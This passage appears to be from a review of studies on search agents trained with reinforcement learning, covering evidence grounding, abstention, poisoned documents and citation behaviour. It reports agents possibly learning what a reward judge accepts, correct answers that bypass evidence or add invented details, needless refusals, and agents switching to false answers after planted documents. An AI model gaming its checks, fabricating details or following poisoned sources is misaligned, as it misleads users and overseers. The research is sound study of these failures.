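Xu and colleagues then trained a new version of Search-R1, adding a small reward for passing the middle link. They introduced the reward only after the first pass through the training data. Averaged over seven question sets, the score on this link rose from 0.608 to 0.697 and accuracy from 43.1% to 44.7%. When they applied the reward from the start, the link score reached 0.766, but accuracy was only 43.3%.

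They appear to have measured these gains with the same small judge model that supplied the reward, so the agent may partly have learned what that judge accepts. The judge agreed with an author's labels on 91 of 100 examples. The new scores also can't be compared with the earlier ones. On Natural Questions, ordinary Search-R1 scores 0.762 in this comparison and 0.685 in the earlier one, while the version with the format reward scores 0.429 here and 0.241 earlier.

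### The same models before and after learning to search

Liu and colleagues supplied the missing comparison for Search-R1's training method. They gave two Qwen models a search tool and tested them before and after training with the outcome-only reward. For each correct answer, a program checked whether any retrieved text contained that answer.

| Model and questions | Correct answers with evidence, before | Correct answers with evidence, after |
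|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, average of seven sets | 75.0% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MuSiQue | 88.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Bamboogle | 84.0% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, average of seven sets | 89.3% | 92.3% |

The averages rose slightly for both models, though Liu and colleagues emphasize the two large falls. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, and the trained 3B model got 35 of them exactly right, so its percentage is based on few answers. Still, the model's searches got worse there, finding a text containing the answer for 44 questions before training and 24 afterwards. On MuSiQue, the share of questions with such a text also fell, from 25.8% to 21.9%. Both sets require the model to combine several facts, which makes the evidence harder to find.

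Outcome-only training therefore did not make these agents less grounded overall, though it did on some hard questions. The check covers only the final answer, so an agent that retrieves the right document, answers correctly and adds invented details would pass. The medical test would count those details against it.

The proposed remedy changes each token's advantage by at most 10%, giving slightly more credit to searches that find the evidence and slightly less to correct answers that bypass it. For the 3B model, the share of correct answers with evidence rose from 76.9% to 93.4%, and average accuracy rose by 5.7 points over outcome-only training. *MCite-RL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to mark the part of a page image that supports an answer. Accuracy was also higher there when rewards for citations were added, so developers need not choose between accuracy and support.

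### When the evidence is missing or false

An agent should decline to answer when its documents do not contain the answer. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) deleted the passages that answered a set of questions and told the models that they could abstain. Qwen2.5-7B abstained 47% of the time before training with Search-R1's method and 3% to 14% of the time afterwards, depending on the training run. The same thing happened, for the same reason, to models trained only on solvable mathematics problems.

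However, every model in the study abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B must therefore have declined well over a third of the questions it could have answered from the documents. Training removed many of these needless refusals along with the justified ones.

Yang and colleagues also added false documents to the collection. When it contained eight paraphrased copies of a false claim, Search-R1 switched to the false answer on 66% of the questions it had previously got right, compared with 61% for the model it was trained from. The agent still follows a document it retrieved, so this is a problem of factuality and of choosing sources. In the same conditions, an agent that Yang and colleagues trained with the outcome-only reward found the true source 31.2% of the time, compared with 20.1% for the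 untrained model.

### Citations when everyone reads the same passages

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents trained from it (Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search) when none of them could choose their evidence. All four received the same five passages for each question.

The researchers took four words from a claim in the model's answer, added them to a passage the model had not cited for that claim, and asked the question again. In one case, the untrained model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot of a Batman television episode. Its citation evidently depended more on matching words than on which passage answered the question.

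On Natural Questions, citations moved in this way for 14.0% of the untrained model's claims, 12.8% of Search-R1's, 14.1% of ReSearch's and 14.7% of R-Search's. The only significant change in the study was a rise for R-Search on questions from *RAGTruth*. The study could reliably detect changes of about seven points, so it could have missed smaller ones.

Little changed here, whereas fabrication rose by 15 points in the medical experiment. The damage may occur mainly when an agent controls its own searches. Or the tests may measure different things, since a model can keep its old citation habits while adding more claims from memory. The medical agent's questions were also easier to answer without reading.

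The choice of what to publish may also affect these findings. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) and *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) also blame outcome-only rewards for shortcuts and ignored evidence. Both propose a new reward, as do the medical study and most of the others here, and a new reward looks more useful when the problem it solves is large. The study with fixed passages trained no agent of its own.

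Its results on refusals also differ from those of Yang and colleagues. With fixed passages, Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the questions from Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the untrained model. Search-R1 had learned to search again when its documents were not enough, but it could not do so in this test.
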